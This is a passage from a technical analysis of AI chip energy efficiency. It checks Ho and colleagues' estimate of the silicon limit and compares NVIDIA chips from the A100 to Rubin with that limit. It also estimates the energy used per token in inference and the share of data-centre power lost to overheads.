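Ho and colleagues run a simulation that draws a random value for each parameter from its range and repeats the calculation many times. The draws are log-uniform, which means that a value between 30 and 300 switches is as likely as one between 300 and 3,000. Because some parameters may depend on each other in unknown ways, the simulation also links them with random correlations, which widens the spread of results.

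The geometric mean of the results is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule at 4 bits. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction.

The H100's rating of 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J is for 16-bit numbers, so the comparison needs a conversion. The simplest way to multiply two numbers combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, which takes 16 combinations at 4 bits and 256 at 16 bits. Ho and colleagues therefore divide by 16:

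4.7 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 16 ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J at 16 bits

That is about 207 times the H100's figure. One standard deviation either way gives roughly 40 to 1,000 times, which Ho and colleagues summarise as room for a further 50- to 1,000-fold improvement. They also give a 50% chance that progress will stop before reaching about 200-fold. That probability is only as reliable as the ranges they chose, because it is not based on a record of past technologies reaching their limits.

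The table below shows where the 207 comes from by putting three sets of single values into the formula. The first set describes roughly what chips use now, the second comes from the industry roadmap for 2037, and the third uses the logarithmic midpoint of each of Ho and colleagues' ranges. All three assume 300 switches and 300 wires per 4-bit operation.

| | Today | 2037 roadmap | Midpoint of the model |
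|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (aJ) | 30 | 17 | 0.17 |
| Wire capacitance (pF/cm) | 2 | 2 | 0.63 |
| Wire length (nm) | 240 | 190 | 49 |
| Voltage (V) | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.245 |
| Transistor energy per 4-bit operation (J) | 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Wire energy per 4-bit operation (J) | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Total per 16-bit operation (pJ) | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.0017 |

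For the midpoint, the transistors use 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ × 300 = 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. The wires use 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ farads per metre × 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ metres × 300 × 0.06 volts squared = 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. The total is 1.07 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, or 9.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. After the conversion to 16 bits, this is about 400 times the efficiency of the H100.

The simulated mean is only half that, because the transistor and wire energies add. When a random draw gives the transistors a very low energy and the wires a high one, the wires account for most of the total, and the reverse happens just as often. The average result is therefore worse than the result calculated from average values.

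With today's values, the formula gives 0.26 picojoules for a 16-bit operation. The H100 uses 0.7 picojoules at its rated peak, so the formula accounts for just over a third of the real figure. The rest goes to things the formula omits, such as memory. With the roadmap's values for 2037, the energy falls by less than half. Nearly all of the projected gain therefore depends on improvements that the industry does not expect by 2037.

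### Checking the estimate

The paper contains a few numerical slips, none of which changes the conclusion. Ho and colleagues give the Landauer limit at 300 kelvin as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, but that is kT, and the limit is kT ln 2, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. They use the number only to argue that a switch needs about 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ joules or more, and they take that range from other published estimates.

The printed range for the wires has a larger discrepancy. It runs from 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/J, but multiplying out the listed parameters gives 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹. The formula gives the printed figures if V replaces V². The simulation seems to have used the correct formula, because the published mean is 4.7 × 10¹⁵, and if all the parameters vary independently, the overall mean should be roughly 5 × 10¹⁵ with V² and about half that with V. Even if the simulation contained the error, correcting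 it would only double the result, which is well within the stated spread.

The formula for the minimum voltage is also missing a logarithm. As printed, it gives 104 millivolts, but Ho and colleagues quote the correct value, 36 millivolts. This error makes no difference either, because their voltage range starts at 100 millivolts.

The choice of ranges affects the result much more. Under log-uniform sampling, about 60% of the simulated chips run below 0.3 volts, where Intel says new kinds of transistor are necessary, and only 10% run at 0.5 volts or above. If 0.5 volts is the minimum, the midpoint calculation gives about 130 times the H100's energy efficiency instead of 400 times.

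Mamaluy and colleagues regard 0.4 aJ, about 100 kT, as the minimum switching energy for reliable logic, though they think neural networks could tolerate the errors that lower energies cause. About three quarters of the simulated chips have transistors that switch with less than this minimum. Raising the bottom of the range to 0.4 aJ would roughly halve the midpoint result. At the midpoint voltage, 0.17 aJ is the energy of only about four electrons.

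The conversion from 4 to 16 bits could instead make the estimated limit too low. It assumes that energy grows with the square of the precision, which is right for a simple multiplier. But the energy needed to store a number or move it along a wire is proportional to its number of bits, and the energy for adding is also closer to proportional. The H100's ratings follow the proportional rule, since going from 16 bits to 8 doubles its speed at the same power. If energy were proportional to precision all the way down, the conversion would divide by 4 instead of 16, which would raise the limit fourfold to over 800 times the H100. Comparing at 8 bits, while keeping the squared rule for the limit, gives about 400 times.

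Ho and colleagues' most optimistic assumption is probably that only the wires inside the arithmetic unit count. At the midpoint values, each operation charges about 15 micrometres of wire. Sending a single bit one millimetre across the same chip would take about 4 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules), roughly 18 times the energy of an average 4-bit operation at the limit. A 4-bit number sent that far would have to be used in about 70 operations before the arithmetic took as much energy as moving it. Matrix multiplication can reuse each number many times, but fetching data from separate memory chips uses far more energy still. The estimate should therefore be read as a limit for arithmetic on data already in place, and a complete chip would use more energy per operation.

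Most of these corrections lower the estimate, though the one for precision raises it. On balance they seem to favour the lower half of the range, from a few tens to about 200 times the H100, but none is certain enough to rule out the rest of the range.

Later writers have tended to reuse the figure without testing it. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of automation, uses a central value of 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J and a range of 1.6 × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷, two standard deviations either side. The central value is for 4-bit operations, and a model that counts 16-bit operations should use one sixteen times lower. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Ho and colleagues in support of a CMOS minimum of about 100 femtojoules per operation, but their result is about 3.4 femtojoules at 16 bits and 0.2 at 4 bits. If the minimum were 100 femtojoules, chips could become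 only seven times more energy-efficient than the H100.

### What the industry expects

The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) provides a partly independent check. Engineers from chipmakers, equipment suppliers and universities write it to set out what manufacturers will need over about the next 15 years, so it describes a plausible path rather than a limit.

*More Moore* (2020), the IRDS chapter on conventional chips, forecast that energy per switch would fall by about 11% with each new manufacturing generation, or node, up to 2034. The industry's target was more than 30% per node. Over the six nodes covered, the forecast adds up to a reduction of a little under half. The chapter attributed the slow progress to the slow decline of voltage and capacitance. It also forecast that heat would limit processors. A processor of fixed size would do 14 times as much work by 2034 if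 engineers could solve the cooling problem, but only 3.8 times if they could not.

The 2022 edition was no more optimistic. Frank and Lewis (2022), in *Continued Efficiency Scaling of General Digital Compute via Reversible Computing*, read it as forecasting only a twofold gain in basic energy efficiency over 15 years. They note that by 2037, each of the thin silicon sheets that carry current in a transistor would switch with only about 14 electrons, or 3 at low voltage. Frank works on reversible computing, so a poor outlook for ordinary chips helps his case, but the 2020 forecast supports his reading.

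More recent figures support the same conclusion. *How to Identify Suitable Gate Dielectrics for Transistors based on Two-Dimensional Semiconductors* (2025) reproduces the roadmap's requirements for densely packed transistors. The supply voltage falls from 0.65 volts in 2025 to 0.6 in 2031 and stays there in 2037, which by itself cuts switching energy by 15%. The listed dimensions imply a gate capacitance of about 61 attofarads in 2025 and 46 in 2037. Multiplying capacitance by the voltage squared gives 26 attojoules per switch in 2025 and 17 in 2037, a reduction of about a third. Mamaluy and colleagues' simulation gives a capacitance of 64 attofarads for a current transistor, so the 2025 capacitance estimate is probably sound.

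TSMC (2025) announced that A14, a process due in 2028, will use up to 30% less power than its 2-nanometre process, N2, at the same speed. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC claims 4.2X efficiency gain over a decade from N7 to A14* reports a later figure of 27%, and a 4.2-fold gain in efficiency from N7, the 2018 process, to A14. A16, a version of the 2-nanometre generation that supplies power from the back of the chip, will use 15 to 20% less power than N2P, an improved N2, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology*. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* reports that TSMC has moved A16's volume production from 2026 to 2027.

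Part of the gap between 11% and 30% per node may come from what each figure measures. TSMC compares whole circuits at equal speed, so its figure can include the power saved by running faster transistors at a lower voltage, as well as gains from better layout and wiring. A customer who uses the new process to run chips faster gives up the saving from lower voltage. TSMC also has a commercial interest in reporting large savings. But the IRDS has a mixed record. *the pace of progress 4 years later* reports that several of its milestones have slipped a long way, which the roadmap itself attributes partly to better layout and packaging reducing the need to shrink transistors.

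Even at TSMC's pace of 4.2 times a decade, better manufacturing alone would take about 37 years to deliver a 207-fold gain. Chip designers can improve efficiency faster than that for a while by reducing overheads, as they have with specialised AI chips. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades Research and Development Roadmap* (2024) targets a 100-fold improvement in ten years and a 1,000-fold improvement in twenty, according to Mamaluy and colleagues. They argue that better digital switches cannot achieve this, because a single digital multiplication and addition takes thousands of switches plus the wiring between them. A 1,000-fold gain is also at the upper end of what Ho and colleagues think CMOS can achieve.

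### What the definition of CMOS leaves out

All these limits apply to a technology that Ho and colleagues define narrowly. They include FinFETs and other refinements of the ordinary silicon transistor, but exclude:

- analog computing
- machines that store or send information by means other than electric charge, such as light or the magnetic spin of electrons
- reversible or "adiabatic" circuits, which charge and discharge gradually so that they can recover most of the energy
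- computing inside the memory itself, without a separate processor
- engineered nanomaterials, such as wires made of carbon nanotubes

Some of these exclusions matter more than others. Adiabatic circuits can use ordinary silicon transistors, so CMOS chip factories could in principle make them. Using transistor data from the IRDS, Sandia National Laboratories (2023), where Frank then worked, suggested that adiabatic circuits could improve raw efficiency more than 100-fold. That calculation covers only switching, and Frank and Lewis list several problems that engineers would have to solve first, including how to build power supplies that recycle the energy. Computing inside memory would reduce data movement, which the 207-fold figure mostly ignores, so it could benefit a working chip more than a comparison with that figure suggests.

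The boundary is also unclear in places. Ho and colleagues borrow a definition of nanomaterials that covers anything with a dimension under 100 nanometres. Read literally, it would exclude the silicon sheets in TSMC's 2-nanometre transistors. Ho and colleagues presumably meant to include these transistors, since the industry regards them as the normal successor to the FinFET.

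## How efficient AI chips are now: evidence from specifications

Ho and colleagues estimated how much more energy-efficient silicon chips could become, using the H100 as the baseline. NVIDIA has released two generations of chips since the H100, so some of that improvement has already happened. How much depends on which data sheet figures are used. How soon the rest might follow depends on the pace of improvement, for which there is a long record.

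### The historical pace

Jonathan Koomey, an American energy researcher, compiled the best-known record of computing efficiency. In 2011 he and three colleagues found that the number of computations a computer could perform per kilowatt-hour had doubled about every 1.6 years since the 1940s, a trend that became known as Koomey's law. The doubling time is often rounded to a year and a half. In Electronic Design in 2016, Koomey and Samuel Naffziger, of the chipmaker AMD, put the total gain between the mid-1940s and 2000 at ten orders of magnitude. The record covers general-purpose computers running at full speed, and it counts "computations" rather than operations at a fixed precision.

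Growth in computing's energy efficiency slowed after 2000. Koomey's original work did not examine those later years in detail. When he did, he found that efficiency doubled every 2.6 years (*Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, 2016), close to the 2.7 years he had given in *Our article, "Efficiency's brief reprieve"* (2015). AMD's data on its own processors from 2008 to 2016 fell almost exactly on this slower trend. Over a decade, doubling every two and a half years gives a sixteenfold gain, compared with a hundredfold gain from doubling every year and a half.

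Koomey attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, the practice of shrinking transistors and lowering their voltage in proportion to their size. Halving all of a transistor's dimensions roughly halves its capacitance. If the voltage also halves, the switching energy, which is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, falls to about an eighth. Once the voltage stopped falling, the same shrink only cut the energy by about half.

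The energy efficiency of laptops kept improving quickly for a while because designers found ways to save power when the machine was idle. By Koomey and Naffziger's measure of typical use, the efficiency of AMD's laptop chips doubled about every 1.7 years from 2008 to 2016. Saving idle power helps little with AI chips, because their owners try to keep them busy all the time, so the slower trend is the relevant one.

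Other records of computing at full speed also show modest efficiency gains. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019), which draws on more than 4,000 products, found that the efficiency of graphics chips doubled every three to four years, or about 19 to 26% a year. In *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025), the best supercomputer score rose from 4.5 billion operations per joule in late 2013 to 65 billion in 2023, or about 31% a year. The ranking tests 64-bit arithmetic, so none of that gain came from using shorter numbers.

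AI chips have improved somewhat faster. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, finds that the efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs (Google's AI chips) has doubled every two years. His figures are for 16-bit arithmetic and for chips known by October 2024. They come from Epoch AI's database of specifications for over 180 chips of the deep-learning era, mostly taken from the makers' data sheets.

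The 40% figure is uncertain. Epoch AI repeats it in its November 2026 overview but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is growth of 29% a year. At 40% a year, efficiency would double in 2.1 years. In the same overview, Epoch AI puts the computation per watt of NVIDIA's B200, from 2024, at roughly three times that of the A100, from 2020. That is growth of about 32% a year, so the slower rate may describe NVIDIA's main chips better.

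Some of the past gain also came from changes that chipmakers can make only once. The main one was the tensor core, a circuit that multiplies small blocks of numbers in a single step, which NVIDIA introduced in 2017. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put growth in the raw speed of GPUs at around 20% a year, with tensor cores and shorter numbers providing further improvement.

### Reading the data sheets

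NVIDIA's published speeds need converting before they can go in a table, because the company often lists the total for several chips and quotes a "sparse" rate, which counts multiplications by zero that the chip skipped. For a board of eight B200s, NVIDIA lists 72 petaFLOPS at FP8 (one petaFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations a second). The dense rate, with nothing skipped, is half that, or 36 petaFLOPS for the board and 4.5 per chip.

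For Rubin, the generation that went into full production in 2026, NVIDIA lists FP4 speeds of 50 petaFLOPS (sparse) for inference and 35 (dense) for training. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) point out in *Vera Rubin*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that NVIDIA gets its claimed fivefold gain over the previous generation by comparing Rubin's sparse 50 with the older chip's dense 10. Comparing dense speeds gives a 3.5-fold gain. They say programmers mostly ignored the older kind of sparsity because it forced half of a model's values to zero, which made the model less accurate. Rubin instead finds zeros while it is running, which might work better, though many engineers doubt it.

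Rubin's power is harder to establish because NVIDIA's specification pages list the chip's speed but not its wattage. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* passed on a report, unconfirmed by NVIDIA, that the company had raised the rating from 1,800 watts to 2,300. The best explanation is from Chu and colleagues, who describe the two figures as settings on the same chip that the owner can change in software. Max-P, at 2,300 watts, gives the most speed, and Max-Q, at 1,800, gives what NVIDIA regards as the most work per watt. Switching a rack from Max-Q to Max-P raises its power by 20% but its performance by much less.

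NVIDIA's figures for whole systems are consistent with this range. The company says an eight-chip Rubin server uses about 24 kilowatts, or 3 kilowatts per chip including the rest of the server. It also says a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubins, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip. In *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt*, NVIDIA puts the total power of a Rubin site at 1.1 times what its computing equipment uses. That leaves about 2.3 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the processors, switches and network, so the site could not run every chip at 2,300 watts. The 40,000-chip figure assumes software that manages the chips' power, but NVIDIA still counts every chip at its full peak speed.

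The table gives dense speeds only. The last three columns are in trillions of operations per joule.

| Chip | Power (W) | FP16 (petaFLOPS) | FP8 (petaFLOPS) | FP4 (petaFLOPS) | FP16 per joule | FP8 per joule | FP4 per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 400 | 0.31 | – | – | 0.8 | – | – |
| H100 (2022) | 700 | 1.0 | 2.0 | – | 1.4 | 2.9 | – |
| B200 (2024) | 1,000 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
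| B300 (2025) | 1,100 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 12.3 |
| Google Ironwood (2025) | about 1,090 | 2.3 | 4.6 | – | 2.1 | 4.3 | – |
| Rubin (2026), Max-P | 2,300 | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15.2 |
| Rubin (2026), Max-Q | 1,800 | up to 4 | up to 17.5 | up to 35 | up to 2.2 | up to 9.7 | up to 19.4 |

The power figures vary in quality. Andy Sun's online comparison of NVIDIA's systems lists 1,000 watts for the B200 on an eight-chip board and up to 1,200 watts in the denser GB200 system. The server maker Supermicro lists 1,100 watts for the B300. Google gave a speed for Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU, but no wattage per chip, so the table divides the nearly 10 megawatts Google quoted for a group of 9,216 chips by the number of chips. If that total includes other equipment, the chip is more efficient than the table shows.

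The Max-Q row is an upper bound because it assumes that Rubin loses no speed at the lower setting. By Chu and colleagues' figures, Max-P adds less than 20% to Rubin's speed, so Rubin keeps at least five sixths of its speed at Max-Q. Its FP8 efficiency at Max-Q is therefore between 8.1 and 9.7 trillion operations per joule.

A separate calculation supports the Max-P row. gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026), a blog post that relays SemiAnalysis's numbers, reports that dense FP8 performance per watt rose 47% from the H100's generation to the B200's, and nearly 83% from the B200's to Rubin. The post is weak evidence by itself, but the arithmetic works with 1,200 watts for the B200-generation chip and 2,300 for Rubin.

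The most efficient chip at 16 bits may be Meta's MTIA, which the company designed for its own data centres. Rahman lists it at up to 2.1 trillion operations per joule in 2024, about as efficient as NVIDIA's Rubin two years later.

### How much comes from shorter numbers

Rubin's improvement over the H100 could be anything from 1.2-fold to nearly sevenfold, depending on the precision.

| Comparison | Rubin at 2,300 W | Rubin at 1,800 W, at most | Growth per year |
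|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 on both | 1.2 times | 1.6 times | 5–12% |
| FP8 on both | 2.7 times | 3.4 times | 28–36% |
| FP4 on Rubin, FP8 on the H100 | 5.3 times | 6.8 times | 52–61% |

At 16 bits, Rubin is no more efficient than the B200, and at its higher power setting it is about a quarter less efficient. This is mostly because NVIDIA expects most AI work to move to the FP8 and FP4 formats, so it improved the circuits for those and left the 16-bit circuits as they were. According to Chu and colleagues, Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as the GB200 at FP8 and FP4 because it has 40% more processing units, its clock runs 25% faster, and each unit does twice as much arithmetic per clock cycle (1.4 × 1.25 × 2 = 3.5). The doubling applies only to FP8 and FP4.

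NVIDIA has cut performance in other formats even more sharply. The B200 can do 4.5 quadrillion operations a second on 8-bit whole numbers, but by NVIDIA's figures Rubin can do only 0.25 quadrillion. A chip's rating at one precision can therefore rise or fall for reasons unrelated to how much energy it uses to switch a transistor.

Dividing a chip's power by its number of transistors and its clock speed gives a rough average for the energy each transistor uses per clock tick. The H100, with 80 billion transistors at 1.83 billion ticks a second, uses 4.8 attojoules. Rubin, with 336 billion transistors at 2.38 billion ticks a second and a power of 2,300 watts, uses 2.9 attojoules, a 1.7-fold improvement in four years. That is about 14% a year, close to the 15% implied by TSMC's 4.2-fold gain over a decade.

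The rest of Rubin's FP8 gain came from design. Rubin completes 1.6 times as many FP8 operations per transistor per clock tick as the H100, and multiplying this by the other factor of 1.66 gives the 2.7-fold gain in the table. It completes about a quarter fewer 16-bit operations per transistor per tick than the H100, so its FP16 gain is only 1.2-fold.

Over a longer period, shorter number formats have contributed more to efficiency. Rubin (2026) running FP4 performs 20 to 25 times as many operations per joule as an A100 (2020) running 16-bit arithmetic. Halving the length of a number roughly doubles a chip's speed, so going from 16 bits to 4 should account for a factor of four. The remaining five- or sixfold gain is about 30 to 36% a year. On Rubin, however, FP4 is 8.75 times as fast as FP16, because NVIDIA gave more of the chip to short formats. If all of that counts as a gain from shorter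 formats, efficiency at 16 bits has improved two- to threefold in six years.

However the gain is divided, the part that came from lower precision can't continue for long. Going from four bits to one takes only two halvings, so if each halving doubles speed, arithmetic could become at most four times faster, even if models could work with one-bit numbers. A four-bit number can already take only sixteen values, so NVIDIA's version of FP4 gives each group of 16 numbers its own scale factor to make those values cover the range the group needs.

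Rubin's newest number format suggests that the number of bits used to store each parameter can keep falling after the precision of the arithmetic has stopped falling. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) describes a mode that stores each parameter as a 3-bit index into a table of eight values. Each table is shared by 512 parameters and adds an eighth of a bit per parameter, for a total of 3.125 bits. The values in the table are 8-bit numbers, which the chip multiplies at FP8. The mode therefore saves memory and the energy of moving parameters out of memory, but the multiplication uses as much energy as ordinary FP8.

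NVIDIA has turned to sparsity for its next gain in arithmetic speed. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the company presented its recent chips as a progression from FP8 to FP4 and then to Rubin's sparsity. In one form of sparsity, according to Ibarra and colleagues, the chip keeps two of every four intermediate values and discards the others. They noted in July 2026 that NVIDIA had published nothing on how this affects accuracy. In August NVIDIA presented its own measurements, in which sparse models performed about as well as dense ones on several tests. Even if those results hold in general use, the increase from 35 to 50 petaFLOPS is only about 1.4-fold, less than another halving of precision would bring.

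### The distance to the limits

With their squared rule for precision, Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the silicon limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule at 4 bits, about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ at 8 and 2.9 × 10¹⁴ at 16. Dividing by Rubin's figures gives the gap that remains:

| Precision | Gap at 2,300 W | Gap at 1,800 W, at least |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 167 times | 131 times |
| FP8 | 154 times | 121 times |
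| FP4 | 309 times | 242 times |

The gap at FP4 is bigger than the 207-fold gap that Ho and colleagues calculated for the H100 at 16 bits, but not because Rubin is less efficient. It is bigger because the squared rule implies that 4-bit arithmetic should use a sixteenth of the energy of 16-bit arithmetic, while on Rubin it uses about a ninth. The FP4 comparison is probably the most reliable of the three because the original estimate was for 4-bit numbers and needs no conversion.

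AI chips are still far from the thermodynamic limit. Forethought's ceiling on energy efficiency for 8-bit operations is around four million times what Rubin achieves at FP8.

If efficiency grows at a steady rate, the time needed to close a gap is:

years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(1 + annual growth)

If efficiency improves by 40% a year, the smallest gap in the table would take about 14 years to close. At 34% a year, the rate at which the efficiency of whole AI supercomputers has grown, the largest gap would take about 20 years. Rubin's successors would then reach the silicon limit some time between 2040 and 2046.

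The factor-of-five uncertainty in the limit moves the date by about five years either way at these rates. The next table uses the FP8 gap at 2,300 watts and also includes growth of 15% a year, roughly what better manufacturing alone has produced.

| Silicon limit | Gap | Date at 40% | Date at 34% | Date at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation lower | 31 times | 2036 | 2038 | 2051 |
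| Central estimate | 154 times | 2041 | 2043 | 2062 |
| One standard deviation higher | 770 times | 2046 | 2049 | 2074 |

An early date in this table means that chips stop improving after a 31-fold gain, which would limit how cheap computation can become. Most of the corrections to Ho and colleagues' estimate would lower the limit, which makes the top row more likely.

The growth rate matters more than the limit, and growth of 34 to 40% a year looks optimistic for the next two decades. At fixed precision, NVIDIA's chips have improved by at most 36% a year since the H100, and that took a redesign to favour low-precision arithmetic. Designers can presumably find more savings of this kind, but each one leaves less overhead to remove, and eventually most of the improvement will have to come from manufacturing. Progress also tends to slow as a technology approaches a limit. The dates in the 40%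 and 34% columns are therefore better read as the earliest plausible dates than as forecasts.

### Peak speed and working speed

These ratings are all peaks. To reach its FP8 peak, an H100 must perform about 600 operations for each byte it reads from memory. Rubin's memory is around six times faster but its FP8 arithmetic is nearly nine times faster, so it needs about 800 to 900 operations per byte. On work that reuses data too little to reach these ratios, such as producing text for one user at a time, Rubin will fall further below its rated efficiency than the H100 does.

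The memory speed is not yet settled. NVIDIA's pages for three Rubin systems imply 19.2, 20 and 22 terabytes a second for each chip, and Chu and colleagues report that memory makers have had trouble reaching the highest figure. NVIDIA marks some of its Rubin specifications as preliminary.

Efficiency in use can also rise faster than rated efficiency, through better software and faster links between chips. In *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency*, NVIDIA reports that, on one recent model, systems built on the B300's generation deliver up to 25 times as much output per watt as those built on the H100's generation. The chips' rated efficiency differs by a factor of only about four, even when the B300 is rated at FP4 and the H100 at FP8.

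## How efficient whole systems are: evidence from measurements

Much of the difference between a chip's rated efficiency and the efficiency of a working system comes from the energy used to move data. The building that houses the chips also uses power.

### The energy behind one token

A language model answers in two phases, prefill and then decode (Patel and Singh, 2026, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*). During prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens together, so it reads each parameter once and uses it many times. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time and has to read the parameters again for each token. It also reads the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token in the conversation so that the chip doesn't have to recompute them.

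Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each. To produce one token for one user, the chip reads 560 billion bits from memory. This takes 2.8 joules at the 5 picojoules per bit that Ho and colleagues list. Moving the same bits across the processor takes another 0.34 joules, at 0.6 picojoules each. The token also needs about 140 billion operations, which take 0.02 joules at 0.15 picojoules each. Moving the data takes about 150 times as much energy as the arithmetic.

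Energy figures for memory vary widely, and many are old. Patel and Singh quote 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for reading 64 bits, or 20 to 40 per bit, based on much older chips. An H100 can't be using that much. Its memory delivers 27 trillion bits a second, which would take 540 of the chip's 700 watts at 20 picojoules per bit, and more than the whole chip draws at 40. At 5 picojoules per bit, the memory would use about 130 watts, which is plausible. Rubin's memory is about six times faster, so at the same energy per bit it would use around 800 watts, over a third of the chip's power even at the 2,300-watt setting.

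When a model is split across several chips, the chips also have to exchange partial results after each layer. A typical 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers, and its chips exchange roughly 2.6 megabytes per token. Even if sending a bit between chips took ten times as much energy as reading one from memory, this would add only about a thousandth of a joule per token. The delay adds more energy than the transfers do, because the chips keep drawing power while they wait for each other.

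### Batching

Batching means reading each parameter once to serve many requests. The caches are harder to share because each conversation has its own. The table applies the energy figures above to the same model, using the cache sizes Patel and Singh give for Llama 3 70B. It includes only the energy for data movement and arithmetic.

| Joules per token | 1 request, 4,000-token conversation | 64 requests, 4,000 tokens each | 64 requests, 128,000 tokens each |
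|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and moving parameters | 3.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Reading and moving the cache | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1.9 |
| Arithmetic | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Total | 3.2 | 0.13 | 2.0 |

A batch of 64 cuts the energy per token about 25-fold for short conversations but only about 2.5-fold for long ones, from 5.1 joules to 2.0, because the caches account for most of the energy in long conversations. Model designers have responded by shrinking the cache. By Patel and Singh's figures, the cache for a 128,000-token conversation takes up 69 gigabytes with the smallest Llama 2 model but 17 with the similar-sized Llama 3 8B, which shares stored results among parts of the model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek compresses its models' caches further.

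Batching also determines how much of a chip's arithmetic capacity is in use. Engineers estimate this with the roofline model:

speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory speed × operations per byte read)

An H100 must perform about 600 operations for each byte it reads from memory to reach its FP8 peak. An 8-bit parameter takes up one byte and supports two operations per request, so the H100 needs a batch of about 300 requests. Memory usually fills up before the batch gets that large. The caches for 64 conversations of 128,000 tokens would take up 2.7 terabytes, and a Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes.

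NVIDIA's H200 is an H100 with larger, faster memory and the same arithmetic capacity, so comparing the two shows how much memory matters. According to the investment firm Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, the H200 produces up to 1.9 times as many tokens as the H100 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Its memory is only about 1.4 times as fast, so some of the gain presumably came from fitting bigger batches in the larger memory.

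Larger batches make each user wait longer. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports two results for Rubin systems from MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system produced 48,929 tokens a second, but each user got 32 tokens a second and could wait over nine seconds for the first token. With five requests, each user got 161 tokens a second and the first arrived within a fifth of a second, but total output fell to 804 tokens a second.

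The effect on energy efficiency is smaller but still large. On SemiAnalysis's public dashboard, a rack of NVIDIA's GB300 chips running the Chinese model GLM 5.3 processes 7.4 million tokens a second per megawatt with about 56 simultaneous requests, and 1.7 million with about three. These totals evidently include input tokens, which take much less energy to process than output tokens. A figure for tokens per megawatt therefore means little unless the reader also knows the speed each user gets and which tokens were counted.

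### From the chip to the building

Epoch AI's estimate that about 40% of a data centre's power reaches its AI chips is the product of three ratios. A server uses 1.53 times as much power as the AI chips in it. All the computing equipment together uses 1.14 times as much as the servers, and the building at its peak uses 1.4 times as much as the computing equipment:

1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44, and 1 ÷ 2.44 = 41%

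About 41 of every 100 watts that enter the building reach the AI chips. Another 22 go to the ordinary processors, links and storage in the same servers, and 9 go to network switches and management computers. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses take the rest. Epoch AI based the first two ratios on NVIDIA's designs for GB200 systems, so real sites may differ.

Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* gives a higher share, 50 to 60% of the energy used by the largest operators' data centres. The two figures may be compatible, because Epoch AI's describes a building at peak load, when cooling uses the most power. If the building used only 1.1 times as much power as its computing equipment, as NVIDIA assumes for a Rubin site, Epoch AI's method would give 52%.

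Cooling is the easiest of these overheads to reduce. In a liquid-cooled site, coolant carries heat from the racks to water, which releases it outdoors. Many sites also need chillers, which work like refrigerators, but a site designed for Rubin can do without them because Rubin can run on coolant as warm as 45°C. Cutting the building ratio from 1.4 to 1.1 would raise output per megawatt by 27%, but an operator can make that saving only once. Mytton argues in *AI data center energy in 2026* that AI data centres already start with the big savings that earlier data centres made over time, so future gains have to come from chips, software and higher utilisation.

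Low utilisation wastes more energy than cooling does. *From Chips to Grids*, a report by the European think tank interface, puts typical utilisation at 30 to 40% for both training and inference in clusters that serve several clients. Some of the hardware in these clusters is idle, but its cooling, networking and power conversion keep running.

Together, these losses reduce an H100's efficiency in training to about a tenth of its data-sheet rating. At 25% utilisation, the middle of Denain and Wu's range for training, and with 41% of the power reaching the chips, it does about 0.15 trillion 16-bit operations per joule of electricity entering the building. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would then use about 190 gigawatt-hours. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because this estimate assumes that chips draw full power while they wait.

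### Rubin against Blackwell

In July 2026, Ibarra and colleagues compared Rubin with Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and B300. NVIDIA sells both generations in racks of 72 linked chips. The Blackwell racks are called GB200 and GB300.

CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out NVIDIA chips, produced the Rubin results by testing a pre-production Dell rack that was not networked to other racks. Ibarra and colleagues had not verified the results. For Blackwell, they used their own benchmark, InferenceX.

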